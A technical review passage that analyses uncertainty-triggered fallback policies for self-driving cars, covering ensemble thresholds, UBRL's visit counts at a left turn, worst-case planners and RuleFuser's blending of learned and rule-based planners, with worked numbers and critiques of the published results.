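If a car makes four decisions a second and 1% of normal decisions exceed the threshold, the trigger fires 144 times an hour, or once every 25 seconds on average. A threshold of 0.15 in the junction study would have had this effect. At 0.2, fewer than 1% of normal decisions exceeded the threshold, and some of those alarms would only have ruled out one action and left another available.

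To limit false alarms to one an hour, a developer would need a threshold that only one normal decision in 14,400 exceeds. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 43,000 normal decisions without an alarm, or three hours of driving. Confirming a rate of one false alarm per 100 hours would take 300 hours. Both figures assume that successive decisions are independent, but in practice they are similar, so alarms come in clusters and the test has to run longer.

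Each alarm also slows the vehicle for longer than the braking lasts. The highway truck made one decision per second, so a false alarm meant a full second of hard braking and a loss of 4 m/s, about 14 km/h. At its normal acceleration of 1 m/s², the truck needed four seconds to regain that speed. If 1% of its decisions had triggered the fallback, this would have happened 36 times an hour.

Raising the uncertainty threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real failures, because successful and failed drives can have similar uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) reports results from 113,000 simulated drives, with uncertainty measured by dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network and compares the resulting outputs. In the least uncertain tenth of drives, 1.01% ended in a collision, off the road or short of the goal, compared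 with 14.96% in the most uncertain tenth. The measure therefore predicts failure well, but a trigger that fired on the whole top tenth would interrupt about 85 successful drives for every 15 failures.

### Networks that agree and are wrong

An ensemble detects missing data, but its members can all make the same mistake when the data are plentiful but misleading. If every driver in the simulator yields to trucks, ten networks will all learn to expect this, and their estimates will differ little. The networks also share the same observation, so a sensor error can mislead all of them. Hoel's networks received the exact positions and speeds of visible vehicles from the simulator, so these experiments did not test what happens when a sensor shows a blocked road as clear.

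Ensembles, like visit counts, can miss hidden traffic. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) uses an ensemble that predicts the next observation, and warns that the networks may agree even when a vehicle is hidden from view, if the visible scene is simple.

Random prior functions answer part of this objection by keeping the networks' outputs different where data are missing, but they need the right settings. When Hoel and colleagues used too few networks or gave the fixed parts too little weight, the ensemble often failed to flag fast-moving traffic as unfamiliar. With too much weight, it is hard for the trained parts to offset the fixed ones. These settings made little difference in ordinary traffic, so a developer who tested only there would not notice a bad choice. Larger ensembles also take more computing. The ten-network policy in the 2021 study took 72 hours to train on a desktop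 computer, compared with 12 for a single network.

### A mean close to zero

When the mean is small, dividing the standard deviation by it gives a large ratio even if the networks disagree no more than usual. In the junction study, reaching the goal scored 1 point and a collision scored −1, so the mean Q-value approaches zero when success and a crash look about equally likely. Suppose the ten estimates have a standard deviation of 0.04. With a mean of 0.8, the ratio is 0.05 and the rule allows the action, but with a mean of 0.1, the ratio is 0.4 and the rule bars it.

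This error is often harmless, since an action with such a low value is seldom worth taking. A negative mean is more dangerous because it makes the ratio negative, and therefore below any positive threshold, however much the networks disagree. Applied literally, the rule would accept such an action and never use the fallback, even if every available action looked likely to end in a crash. Taking the absolute value of the mean corrects the sign but not the distortion near zero. The highway study was less exposed to these problems because the truck earned up to 1 point per second for driving fast, and its Q-values could approach 100.

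The 2021 study used the variance of the Q-values without dividing by the mean, which avoids both problems but makes the right threshold depend on the scale of the rewards. If a developer doubles every reward, the standard deviation also doubles, so the threshold has to change too.

### Separating missing data from traffic risk

The main addition in 2021 was a way to also measure the randomness of traffic. In an ensemble quantile network, each of the ten members estimates a distribution of possible total rewards instead of one average. The spread within the distribution, averaged over the members, measures traffic risk, while the spread between the members' averages measures epistemic uncertainty.

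In this study, crossing earned 10 points and a collision lost 10. Suppose all ten members predict a 90% chance of crossing safely and a 10% chance of a crash. Each member's average is 8, so the members agree completely, but the outcomes have a standard deviation of 6. Suppose instead that five members predict a certain success and the other five a certain crash. The measured traffic risk is then zero, while the members' averages have a standard deviation of 10. The truck should be cautious in both cases, but more training would help only in the second.

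Hoel and colleagues tested limits on both quantities in the same kind of dense traffic used in training, running 1,000 episodes for each of five trained versions. The thresholds in the table are standard deviations. The backup policy took over when either standard deviation for the chosen action exceeded its threshold.

| Traffic-risk threshold | Disagreement threshold | Collisions | Mean crossing time |
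|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| 3.0 | none | 0.6% | 33.8 s |
| 2.0 | none | 0.5% | 38.4 s |
| 1.5 | none | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| 1.0 | none | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

Limiting traffic risk alone removed all collisions only when the mean crossing time more than doubled, to 71 seconds. Adding a limit on disagreement between the networks also removed them all, with a mean crossing time of 49 seconds. Some of the crashes that remained under looser risk limits evidently came from situations that were rare in training, and preventing those through a general increase in caution adds a lot of crossing time. The absolute collision rates are a poor guide to real roads, because the simulated cars ignored the truck and never braked for it.

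### Traffic behind the vehicle

Braking hard is safe only if the vehicle behind can do the same. Suppose a car follows the highway truck at 25 m/s with a gap of 25 metres, and its driver reacts after 1.5 seconds. If the truck brakes to a stop at 4 m/s², the driver must brake at about 4.8 m/s² to avoid hitting it. The highway study counted anything above 4.5 m/s² as emergency braking, and during training the policy lost 10 points whenever it forced another vehicle to brake that hard. The learned Q-values therefore reflect the effect on following traffic, but the fallback is fixed and does not use these values. In the junction simulations, all other traffic came from the side roads, so nothing could hit the vehicle from behind and the tests could not reveal this danger.

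A truck standing in the junction could cause more collisions, so the 2021 backup policy stopped the truck only if it could stop before the junction while braking at no more than 3 m/s². From 15 m/s, that takes 37.5 metres. If the truck was too close to do this, it carried out the learned policy's action even if the networks disagreed about it.

In response to such objections, Hoel says that real vehicles would need a better fallback and a further layer of protection. Hoel's doctoral thesis, *Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving using Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which covers all three studies, assumes that a separate safety layer always checks the policy's decisions. The ensemble could make that layer intervene less often, but could not guarantee safety by itself. Hoel thinks the ensemble may be more important for finding situations that developers should add to the simulator.

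The response can also be gradual. The highway study suggests a confidence score that falls from 1 at the lowest normal ratio to 0 at the threshold. With those limits at 0.01 and 0.02, a ratio of 0.015 gives a score of 0.5, and a more capable safety function could slow the car slightly. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*. They criticise switching to a backup policy at a threshold because it depends too much on the scenario and on a hand-picked number. Their system still uses an ensemble with random prior functions, but as the policy becomes more uncertain, the system tightens a safety constraint on how fast the car may use up its safety margin. They report that, at simulated junctions without traffic lights, this balanced safety and efficiency better than other safe reinforcement learning methods,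 including in unfamiliar situations.

All these triggers measure how far the learned policy can be trusted, but they don't check whether the fallback would do better. Other systems use ensembles to compare the learned policy with a baseline.

### Rapid switching

Hoel's rules apply the threshold at every decision. If the ratio hovers around 0.02, the highway truck can brake hard for one second, drive on for the next and then brake again. A common engineering remedy is to use two thresholds, so that the fallback might start when the ratio rises above 0.02 and end only when it drops below 0.015. Another is to set a minimum duration for each phase.

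In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) tested fixed durations during training. When the learning policy's uncertainty was high compared with recent values, a rule-based driver took over for a set number of steps, called the commitment. The policy then had to drive by itself during a cooldown. After training, they tested the policies at unfamiliar junctions without the rule-based driver.

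With one step of each, the policy succeeded in 67% of episodes in fairly dense traffic and 53% in the densest. With five steps of each, it succeeded in 74% and 61%. Longer phases brought no further gain. Results varied by about five percentage points between runs, and each setting had only three training runs, so the advantage is plausible but not firmly established. Five steps likely work better because they show how a manoeuvre continues, which a single step teaches little about.

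The commitment could also be useful on the road, but it would lengthen every false alarm. At four decisions a second, five steps last 1.25 seconds, and braking at 4 m/s² for that long slows the car by 5 m/s. The cooldown is harder to justify outside training, because it would prevent the car from using the fallback for 1.25 seconds, however uncertain the policy became. At 10 m/s, the car would travel 12.5 metres in that time.

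A threshold based on recent values would also be risky on the road. If a car drove for a long time in unfamiliar conditions, the many high values would raise the threshold, and the trigger would fire less often. For driving after training, Abouelazm and colleagues instead tested a fixed threshold, set at the 90th percentile of the values from a separate set of validation drives. These values measured traffic risk rather than missing data, and the car came to a stop when they exceeded the threshold. Success in the fairly dense traffic rose from 74% to 76%. But if normal driving resembles the validation drives, about one decision in ten exceeds such a threshold, or 1,440 an hour at four decisions a second.

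## Counting visits and comparing values at an unprotected left turn

*Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes uncertainty-bound reinforcement learning (UBRL), a system from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Unlike Hoel's trigger, UBRL also checks whether the baseline, a rule-based planner, would do better. At every decision, it compares the planner's action with the learned policy's. The car takes the learned action only if it looks better and training has covered both actions often enough. The researchers tested UBRL on an unprotected left turn, where no light stops the traffic the car must cross.

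### Three conditions for the learned action

UBRL trains an ensemble of ten networks to estimate Q-values. Each new piece of experience has an 80% chance of entering each network's data. Every network votes for the actions it rates above the baseline's, and the learned policy proposes the action with the most votes. The car follows the baseline unless the proposal meets three conditions:

- Averaged over the ten networks, its Q-value is at least as high as that of the baseline's action.
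- The share of networks that rate it above the baseline's action exceeds a chosen threshold.
- Both actions have a training count in the current situation that reaches another chosen threshold.

Suppose all ten networks estimate the value of the baseline's action at 0.70. If three estimate the proposed action at 0.95 and seven at 0.65, its mean of 0.74 is higher, but it gets only three votes. If six estimate it at 0.75 and four at 0.45, it gets six votes, but its mean is only 0.63. The vote keeps a few overly high estimates from deciding the choice, while the mean still reflects a few very low ones.

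Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the car will take the best action at every later step. UBRL's networks instead estimate the result of taking an action once and following the baseline from then on:

target for Q(s, a) = r + γ · Q(s′, π_b(s′))

Here r is the immediate reward, γ the discount factor, s′ the next situation and π_b(s′) the baseline's action there. The estimate for the baseline's own action is therefore the value of driving with the baseline throughout, which is the right standard of comparison. This also avoids the error that can arise with human recordings, where an action looks good only because of how the human drivers continued. However, the car makes ten decisions a second, and taking a different action for a tenth of a second before returning to the baseline usually changes the outcome very little. Errors in the networks can easily be larger than the true difference.

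The reward is 1 for completing the turn and 0 for a collision or for standing still for five seconds. With a discount factor of 0.995, a Q-value is roughly the chance of completing the turn, reduced for delay. A crash and a stuck car have the same value, so braking should have a higher Q-value than other actions only if the car can still complete the turn afterwards.

### The lattice planner

The baseline is a lattice planner, a type of trajectory-sampling planner. Every tenth of a second, it generates seven smooth trajectories, each six seconds long. They end at different distances from the middle of the route, up to two metres, and at different speeds, up to 30 km/h. To check them for collisions, the planner predicts the paths of nearby vehicles with a simple model, such as steady motion in a straight line. Of the trajectories that pass, it picks the one with the lowest combined penalty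 for jerky movement, slow progress and distance from the route. If none passes, the car brakes.

The learned policy chooses from the same seven trajectories and one braking trajectory as the planner, so its advantage is in choosing when to use each. Straight-line predictions are often wrong at a junction, where vehicles turn and drivers adjust to one another, while the learned values reflect how the simulated traffic responded.

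UBRL checks its conditions at each decision and doesn't require either policy to stay in control for a minimum time. Every new trajectory starts from the position, speed and acceleration of the previous one. This makes the movement smoother when the policies switch rapidly, but the car can still alternate between going and braking.

### Success at the T-junction

Zhou and colleagues ran the test at a T-junction in CARLA, where the other vehicles reacted to the car with randomly varied driving styles. They collected just over 300,000 frames during training, saved the networks at different stages, and tested them in 1,000 attempts at the turn.

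With training, UBRL's success rate rose from 67.2% to 94.8%. A learned policy without the baseline to fall back on performed worse than the baseline until about 120,000 training steps, so the baseline was most valuable early on. That policy's performance levelled off after about 200,000 steps. Zhou and colleagues warn that real roads could require far more data than this one junction, so a learned policy could remain unreliable for much longer.

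At the start of training, hardly any action can reach the count threshold, so UBRL drives almost like the lattice planner. The planner's success rate is therefore probably close to 67%, which is poor for a fallback. Laroche and colleagues found that a weak baseline is easy to improve on safely, even without a constraint. A better planner would leave less room for improvement, and each mistaken switch away from it would do more harm.

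The success rate also counts a crash and a car that never finds a gap as equal failures. The rise of nearly 28 points could come mostly from fewer collisions or mostly from fewer stuck cars, which would mean very different things for safety.

### Counts of 431, 38 and 0

To check the uncertainty estimates, Zhou and colleagues picked three situation-action pairs from the final moment of a drive, where the true value is easy to calculate because the outcome follows immediately.

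| Training count | Variance of the ten Q-values | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 431 | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| 38 | 0.013 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.017 | 0.13 |

The networks disagreed more where the count was lower, as they should. But the standard deviation for the pair with no training was only about 14% higher than for the pair with a count of 38, so a trigger based on disagreement would need a very precise threshold to separate them, while the count separates them easily. UBRL's networks start from different random settings but lack the fixed random parts of Hoel's networks.

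In both low-count cases, the networks' estimates were still close to the true value. A low count means nobody has checked the estimate, and a car that falls back to the baseline policy whenever the count is low will sometimes reject a correct decision.

### Less than a second of braking

At the start of one episode, the car was entering the junction under the learned policy, and the variance of the Q-values was 0.0073. Two tenths of a second later, the learned policy would have continued and accelerated to more than 5 m/s. The variance for this action had risen to 0.028, and its training count was zero. UBRL therefore took the baseline's action and braked.

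The car slowed to 0.07 m/s, almost a standstill, while another vehicle turned left in front of it. Zhou and colleagues say the car might have hit that vehicle if it had continued. The learned action met the conditions again from 0.6 seconds after the start, and the car completed the turn.

The braking did little harm because the car was moving slowly. It almost stopped in about 0.4 seconds, so even if it braked at 10 m/s², it must have been travelling at no more than about 4 m/s. The episode also went well because a brief stop solved the problem. If the other vehicle had been waiting for the car to clear the junction, braking would have left both vehicles stationary.

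### How much caution pays

Zhou and colleagues varied both thresholds, which gives direct evidence of how caution can reduce performance. They tested the vote threshold after 300,000 training steps. Below 0.4, it made little difference, probably because the other conditions were already stricter. Above 0.4, the car used the learned policy less often as the threshold rose, and its success rate fell towards the baseline's. At 1, the car never used the learned policy, because the share of votes has to exceed the threshold and cannot exceed 100%.

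By that stage, the learned policy was much better than the baseline at this junction, so a stricter vote mostly blocked good actions. The result might have differed early in training or in unfamiliar traffic, where more of the learned policy's proposed actions are bad. A developer who chooses the threshold based on success in familiar traffic will tend to set one that is too permissive for other situations.

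UBRL worked best with a moderate count threshold. With a threshold of zero, it relied on the networks' values alone and did worse, so the count requirement prevented bad decisions that the vote alone would have allowed. When the threshold rose above about 80, success declined because the car rejected actions that the networks had learned well. These results support combining a count with an ensemble, but the threshold of 80 is specific to this junction, these bins and this way of counting.

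### Whether the system always beats the baseline

Zhou and colleagues say that UBRL guarantees better performance than the baseline, and their formal goal is for this to hold in every situation. The argument behind this goal is sound. Suppose that, in every situation, taking the chosen action and then following the baseline is truly at least as good as following the baseline from the start. Then replacing the baseline's decisions one at a time never lowers the expected reward, so the combined policy is at least as good as the baseline in every situation.

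The argument requires true values, but UBRL has only estimates, and these are weakest in the rare situations where it needs protection. Suppose the networks have learned nothing about a situation, so that each vote is an independent coin toss. The car can choose from seven alternatives to the baseline's action. If a proposal needs five of the ten votes, the chance that at least one alternative gets them is 99.9%. Even if it needs nine, the chance is about 7%. Choosing the alternative with the most votes favours actions that look good by chance, as choosing the highest Q-value does, so UBRL has to rely mainly on the visit count for protection in such situations.

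However, UBRL counts how many times training has used a pair, not how many times the car has visited it. UBRL trains on a batch of 64 stored frames after every driving step, so it uses each frame about 64 times on average. It also deliberately replays dangerous cases more often. A count of 80 can therefore come from a single recorded moment.

Suppose a car once pulled out in front of a fast vehicle and got across by luck. About eight of the ten networks train on this success. After enough replays, those eight assign pulling out a higher value than waiting, the mean rises, and the count passes the threshold. If waiting also has a sufficient count, pulling out meets all three conditions based on one trial. Counting separate drives instead of training updates would prevent this. SPIBB counts recorded visits, and its theorem requires far more of them than any threshold tested here.

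The experiment cannot settle the claim either, because it measured average success at the junction where the system had trained. Suppose 5% of attempts involve a rare situation in which UBRL succeeds 30% of the time and the baseline 67%. That shortfall would lower UBRL's overall success rate by less than two points, which a total gain of 28 points would hide. UBRL beat its baseline on average at every stage tested, but the results don't show that it did so in each rare situation.

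### A trillion cells

To count similar situations together, Zhou and colleagues divide the range of each variable in the observation into ten bins. The observation contains the location, speed and heading of the car and of the vehicles around it. Location takes two coordinates, so there are four variables per vehicle, or twelve for the car and two others. Ten bins for each of the twelve variables make 10¹² (a trillion) cells.

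The 300,000 frames cover at most 300,000 of these cells, or 0.00003%. At ten frames a second, visiting each cell once would take more than 3,000 years. The system can store the counts, because it keeps only the situations that have occurred, but it cannot collect enough data to fill the cells.

Real traffic uses far fewer cells because vehicles keep to their lanes. If all three vehicles follow fixed paths, distance along the path and speed are enough to describe each one. These six dimensions give a million cells and, with eight actions, eight million cell-action pairs to count, which is still 27 times the number of frames. Traffic also repeats itself, so some pairs reach counts in the hundreds while most stay at zero.

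Each additional vehicle multiplies the number of cells by 10,000. A parked car at the edge of the scene, irrelevant to the turn, can therefore make a familiar situation look new and shift control to the baseline. Wider bins would help, but the existing ones are already coarse. If positions range over 50 metres, each bin is five metres wide. A vehicle approaching at 8 m/s covers that distance in 0.6 seconds, and a difference of 0.6 seconds can decide whether a turn is safe. A cell can have a high count that comes entirely from turns made with a larger gap than the current one. Halving the width of every bin would reduce this error but multiply the number of cells by 4,096.

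### From a roundabout to the road

UBRL grew out of earlier work by the same group. In *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2021) made the rule-based policy the default. The learned policy intervened only when the rule-based policy seemed to have difficulty and confidence in the learned policy was high. In simulations of a two-lane roundabout, the combination did better than either policy alone.

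The confidence came from the Lindeberg–Lévy theorem, a form of the central limit theorem. Under this theorem, the average of n independent results has an error of about σ/√n, where σ is their standard deviation. Suppose the learned policy averages 0.8 and the baseline 0.7, both with a standard deviation of 0.4. The confidence that the learned policy is better is about 76% with 16 trials of each and above 99.9% with 400.

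The theorem applies to large samples, and a simple use of it fails on very small ones. For example, three successes in three trials have a standard deviation of zero, so the formula would give complete confidence.

A later version, dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning, keeps learning from data collected while the car drives. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*, tested it in simulation and on an experimental vehicle. They report that it matched or outperformed the default driving policy at every stage, and that more training never made it perform worse. They also demonstrated it on a vehicle at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics. According to Xinhua's *Chinese scientists develop new method to guarantee self-driving safety*, the team planned larger trials on open roads.

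Road tests show that a real car can run such a system and improve at situations it meets often, but they provide much less evidence about rare ones. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers.

### Planning for the worst prediction

The Tsinghua group also built a planner with no threshold. In *Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023) train several networks, each on a different sample of the data, to predict how nearby vehicles will move. The planner chooses among nine trajectories and a braking action. It evaluates each option under every network's predictions and picks the one with the best worst-case result.

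Suppose that going scores −20 without a crash and braking scores −60, and that a crash subtracts a further 500 points. If all five networks predict a clear path, the car goes. If one of them predicts a 20% chance of a crash, going scores −120 under that network. The average over the five networks is −40, so a planner that used averages would still go. The conservative planner compares −120 with −60 and brakes. In familiar traffic, the networks make similar predictions, so the caution largely disappears by itself.

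The researchers tested the planner on 300 versions of a left turn in CARLA, with 50 attempts at each. The amount of training data varied greatly between versions, and some had none. The efficient planner in the table uses a single network. The fully conservative one avoids every place another vehicle could physically reach.

| Planner | Attempts without a collision | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient, one network | 96.57% | 4.95 m/s |
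| Worst of 2 networks | 99.2% | 4.57 m/s |
| Worst of 5 networks | 100% | 3.95 m/s |
| Worst of 10 networks | 100% | 3.40 m/s |
| Worst of 20 networks | 100% | 3.19 m/s |
| Fully conservative | 100% | 1.02 m/s |

With five networks, the planner avoided every collision and drove almost four times as fast as the fully conservative one. Adding more networks brought no measurable gain in safety and made the planner slower, because each one can only lower the worst score. With twenty networks, it drove 19% slower than with five. The number of networks therefore controls how cautious the planner is, although its main purpose is to improve the uncertainty estimate.

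The planner slowed down mostly in unusual cases. With five networks, it averaged 4.9 m/s in typical cases and 1.6 m/s in unusual ones, compared with 5.2 and 4.6 m/s for the efficient planner. These averages are hard to compare exactly because the share of unusual cases, inferred from the overall speeds, differs between planners, from about 30% to 89%.

Two examples show the change in behaviour. In a version with 218 training episodes, the networks' predictions were close together, and the planner drove on, as the efficient planner did. In a version with 17, they were spread out and the planner braked, while the efficient planner tried to steer slightly right around the other vehicle and hit it.

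Zhou and colleagues accept that planning for the worst case can cause a deadlock, and in the riskiest cases the planner chose to stop. They reported collisions and speed but no separate rate of completed turns, so some of the perfect safety score may come from cars that waited. The prediction networks also leave out any effect of the car's own actions on other vehicles. The planner therefore cannot learn that a driver would yield if the car edged forward, which often resolves a deadlock.

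### Work since 2025

More recent research has kept the comparison of two policies but often replaced the rule-based baseline with a learned one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, first train a policy with the help of a person who can take over the controls. They then train a second policy by trial and error, starting from a copy of the first. A network estimates the average return Q and standard deviation σ for each policy's action. The confidence that the second policy's action is better is

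Φ((Q₂ − Q₁) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable lies below a value. The car uses the second policy only if this confidence exceeds 85%. With average returns of 100 and 90 and standard deviations of 5, the confidence is 92% and the second policy drives. With standard deviations of 10, it is 76% and the human-guided policy keeps control.

In the MetaDrive simulator, the success rate rose from 83% with the human-guided policy to 91% after the second stage, and average crashes per episode fell from 0.31 to 0.16. But test reward first dropped when the second stage began, by 70% without switching between policies, by 50% when the system compared only average returns, and by 20% with the confidence test.

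Li, Wang and colleagues also present a theorem that limits how far the combined policy can fall below the human-guided one. The limit contains the factor Φ⁻¹(δ), where δ is 1 minus the required confidence. The experiments used δ = 0.15, which makes this factor negative, so the formula implies a gain, yet the reward fell by 20%. The proof assumes the estimated returns are correct, and early in the second stage they evidently were not. The standard deviations don't solve this problem, because they come from a single network and describe how much returns vary, and the estimated variation can be small even in a situation the network has never seen.

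The researchers also trained a vehicle on campus roads at Tianjin University for 100,000 steps, while a person supervised and could take over. The vehicle then completed the training route and handled obstacles and a busy junction on a second route. The researchers did not compare the method with the human-guided policy alone in the road test, so the test shows that the method can run on a real vehicle but does not show what the switching contributes.

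Outside driving, *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method that chooses at each step between a reinforcement learning policy and one that imitates the dataset. The method penalises the reinforcement learning policy for epistemic uncertainty and adjusts the penalty to how random the dataset is, up to a fixed maximum. When a situation is absent from the dataset, the imitation policy is a weaker safeguard than a rule-based planner because neither learned policy has experience of it.

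Other recent work uses uncertainty to improve the learned policy during training. Abouelazm and colleagues trained a policy with a rule-based driver that sometimes took over, which helped only when the driver kept control for several steps at a time. When it took over for single steps, the learned policy did no better than one trained without it. The policy trained without it succeeded in 67% of episodes in fairly dense traffic and 55% in the densest.

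*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* takes the opposite approach to a cautious fallback by making simulated drivers seek out uncertain interactions during training. When the setting that controls this behaviour is zero, the policy drives conservatively. At 0.5, the same network seeks unfamiliar encounters and collides more. In one crossing conflict with the setting at zero, the policy trained this way let the others pass before going, while a policy trained without uncertainty-seeking drove in and crashed. The improvement therefore came from experience gained in training. Such training can reduce the number of unfamiliar situations, but the policy still has no baseline to fall back on in the rest.

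## Blending a learned and a rule-based planner by how familiar the scene is

UBRL gives full control to one policy or the other, so a single extra count can change which one drives. *RuleFuser* (Patrikar, Veer and colleagues, 2024) describes a more gradual method. Its system runs a learned planner and a rule-based planner on the same candidate trajectories and adds the support each candidate receives from both. The learned planner gets more weight when the scene looks more familiar.

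### From a scene to pseudo-counts

At each decision, RuleFuser generates a set of smooth three-second trajectories from the car's current state. A neural network, the encoder, takes the recent positions of the car and its neighbours, the map, the route and one candidate trajectory, and condenses them into a short list of numbers, z. This list is a point in a "latent space", where similar situations should lie close together. The encoder treats each candidate separately, so one scene yields one point for driving on and another for stopping.

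A second network, a normalizing flow, estimates how densely the training data fill the latent space around each point. RuleFuser multiplies this density p by N, the size of the training set, to get a pseudo-count for candidate k:

n_k = N · p(z_k)

The density over the whole space has to add up to 1, so raising it in one region lowers it elsewhere. *Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020), which introduced these pseudo-counts for classification, uses this constraint to keep counts low far from the data without training the network on unfamiliar inputs. When the pseudo-counts are close to zero, the method treats all classes as equally likely. This expresses a classifier's uncertainty but doesn't help a car choose a path, so RuleFuser starts from the preferences of a rule-based planner instead.

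Unlike UBRL's counts of exact cells, a pseudo-count is not a number of recorded scenes. It depends on density, which is measured per unit of volume, and the encoder sets the scale of the space. If the encoder halved the spread of the data along each of eight dimensions, every pseudo-count would rise by a factor of 2⁸ = 256 with no new data.

### The rules as a prior

The rule-based planner scores each candidate against seven rules. In order of importance, they are to avoid collisions, stay on the drivable area, obey traffic lights, keep to the speed limit, make progress, stay near the route and stay aligned with it. The planner may break a less important rule to satisfy a more important one. To predict collisions, it assumes that other vehicles keep their current velocity. RuleFuser converts each candidate's score R_k into a prior count:

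β_k = N_prior · exp(R_k/ζ) / Σ_j exp(R_j/ζ)

The constant ζ sets how strongly the planner favours its best candidates, and N_prior is the total number of counts that the rules can distribute. Bayes' rule then combines the two sources. For the type of prior used here, a Dirichlet distribution, it simply adds the counts:

share of candidate k = (β_k + n_k) / Σ_j (β_j + n_j)

The car follows the candidate with the largest share, after a small correction to the path that the network has also learned.

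### Passing a van or waiting behind it

Suppose a van blocks the lane and the car can pass it or wait. The rule-based planner assigns 70% to waiting and 30% to passing, and N_prior is 100. The learned planner assigns 10% to waiting and 90% to passing, both in a familiar scene with 1,000 pseudo-counts and in an unfamiliar one with 10.

| | Passing | Waiting | Share for passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior from the rules | 30 | 70 | 30% |
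| Familiar scene, learned counts | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Familiar scene, sum | 930 | 170 | 85% |
| Unfamiliar scene, learned counts | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Unfamiliar scene, sum | 39 | 71 | 35% |

The car passes in the familiar scene and waits in the unfamiliar one. The shares change smoothly with the pseudo-counts, but the car's choice switches at 50 pseudo-counts, where the learned planner's lead for passing, 80% of its total, equals the rules' lead of 40 counts for waiting. RuleFuser still has a threshold, but its position depends on the size of each planner's lead. If the rules favoured waiting by 99 to 1, the car would need more than 122 pseudo-counts to pass.

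The rule-based planner also cannot block an action on its own. Even if it gave passing no support, the familiar scene in the example would yield 900 counts for passing and 200 for waiting. A learned planner that is wrong in a familiar scene can therefore override a rule-based planner that predicts a crash.

### Trained in Boston, tested in Singapore

Patrikar and colleagues used recorded drives in Boston and Singapore from nuPlan, a large public dataset. They trained on one city and tested on both. The cities differ in road layout, traffic density, and which side of the road cars drive on. The learned planner in the comparison has the same network as RuleFuser but gives every candidate the same prior.

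The researchers tried 15 values of N_prior and reported the one with the best safety score on separate data from the training city. The safety score runs from 0 to 100, and lower is better. A plan scores 33 if it leaves the road, 67 if it collides and 100 if it does both. The path error is the average distance from the human driver's path over three seconds.

| Trained in → tested in | Planner | Path error | Collisions | Off road | Safety score |
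|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston → Boston | Learned | 0.41 m | 0.76% | 0.10% | 0.55 |
| | Rule-based | 1.04 m | 1.12% | 0.03% | 0.76 |
| | RuleFuser | 0.70 m | 0.74% | 0.05% | 0.51 |
| Boston → Singapore | Learned | 0.76 m | 0.59% | 0.45% | 0.55 |
| | Rule-based | 1.08 m | 0.36% | 0.01% | 0.25 |
| | RuleFuser | 0.96 m | 0.34% | 0.01% | 0.23 |
| Singapore → Singapore | Learned | 0.44 m | 0.39% | 0.14% | 0.31 |
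| | Rule-based | 1.08 m | 0.36% | 0.01% | 0.25 |
| | RuleFuser | 0.80 m | 0.29% | 0.01% | 0.20 |
| Singapore → Boston | Learned | 0.57 m | 1.05% | 0.15% | 0.75 |
| | Rule-based | 1.04 m | 1.12% | 0.03% | 0.76 |
| | RuleFuser | 0.85 m | 0.90% | 0.03% | 0.61 |

RuleFuser had the best safety score in all four tests. Patrikar and colleagues highlight an average improvement of 38% over the learned planner in Singapore, the unfamiliar city, but the rule-based planner alone would have delivered almost all of that gain. RuleFuser improved on the better of the two separate planners by 8% in Singapore and 19% in Boston. The 8% comes mainly from a difference of two collisions per 10,000 plans.

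RuleFuser drove more safely but less like a human. Even in Boston, where it was trained, its path error was 71% larger than the learned planner's. Developers can bring its driving closer to a human's by reducing N_prior, without retraining the network.

Patrikar and colleagues also tested a simpler mix that gives the learned planner the same weight in every scene. At similar path errors, it was less safe than RuleFuser. This comparison is the best evidence that the pseudo-counts improve safety beyond what combining two planners achieves.

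The rule-based planner's collision rate in Boston is the surprising result in the table. The researchers traced it to the assumption of constant velocity. In one case, the planner did not move forward fast enough to avoid a car approaching from behind. But these tests were open-loop, so the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements regardless of the plan. A real driver behind a slow car would usually brake. The test setup may therefore have caused some of the rule-based planner's collisions, and the same bias would make any cautious fallback look worse than it is.

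In a second experiment, the researchers used the same method to predict where vehicles would go, without giving it the route. When trained in Boston and tested in Singapore, the blended predictor put 0.51% of its top predictions off the road, compared with 0.90% for the learned predictor alone and 0.01% for the rules alone. The pseudo-counts in Singapore were 28% of their Boston level, but the learned predictor still had enough weight to cause errors that the rules alone would have avoided.

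### Averaging paths and averaging preferences

Averaging two sensible plans can produce a bad one. If one planner steers 1.5 metres to the left of an obstacle and the other 1.5 metres to the right, the average path hits the obstacle. RuleFuser avoids this by averaging the planners' scores for candidate trajectories and then following one complete trajectory.

The chosen trajectory can still be one that neither planner ranks first. Suppose the learned planner assigns 50% to passing on the left, 40% to stopping and 10% to passing on the right, while the rule-based planner assigns them 10%, 40% and 50%. With equal weights, stopping wins with 40%, against 30% for passing on either side. This compromise is reasonable because both planners gave stopping considerable support.

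The learned correction is a weaker part of the design. The rules score each trajectory before the network adjusts it, and nothing checks the final path against them. In an unfamiliar scene, the network may be unreliable, but it can still adjust the path the rules chose.

Switching between plans can also recreate the averaging problem over time. If left and right have almost equal shares, the car may start to the left, switch to the right at the next decision and end up heading for the obstacle. RuleFuser sets no minimum duration for a choice, and the tests could not reveal such switching because no car followed its plans. Patrikar and colleagues list closed-loop tests as future work.

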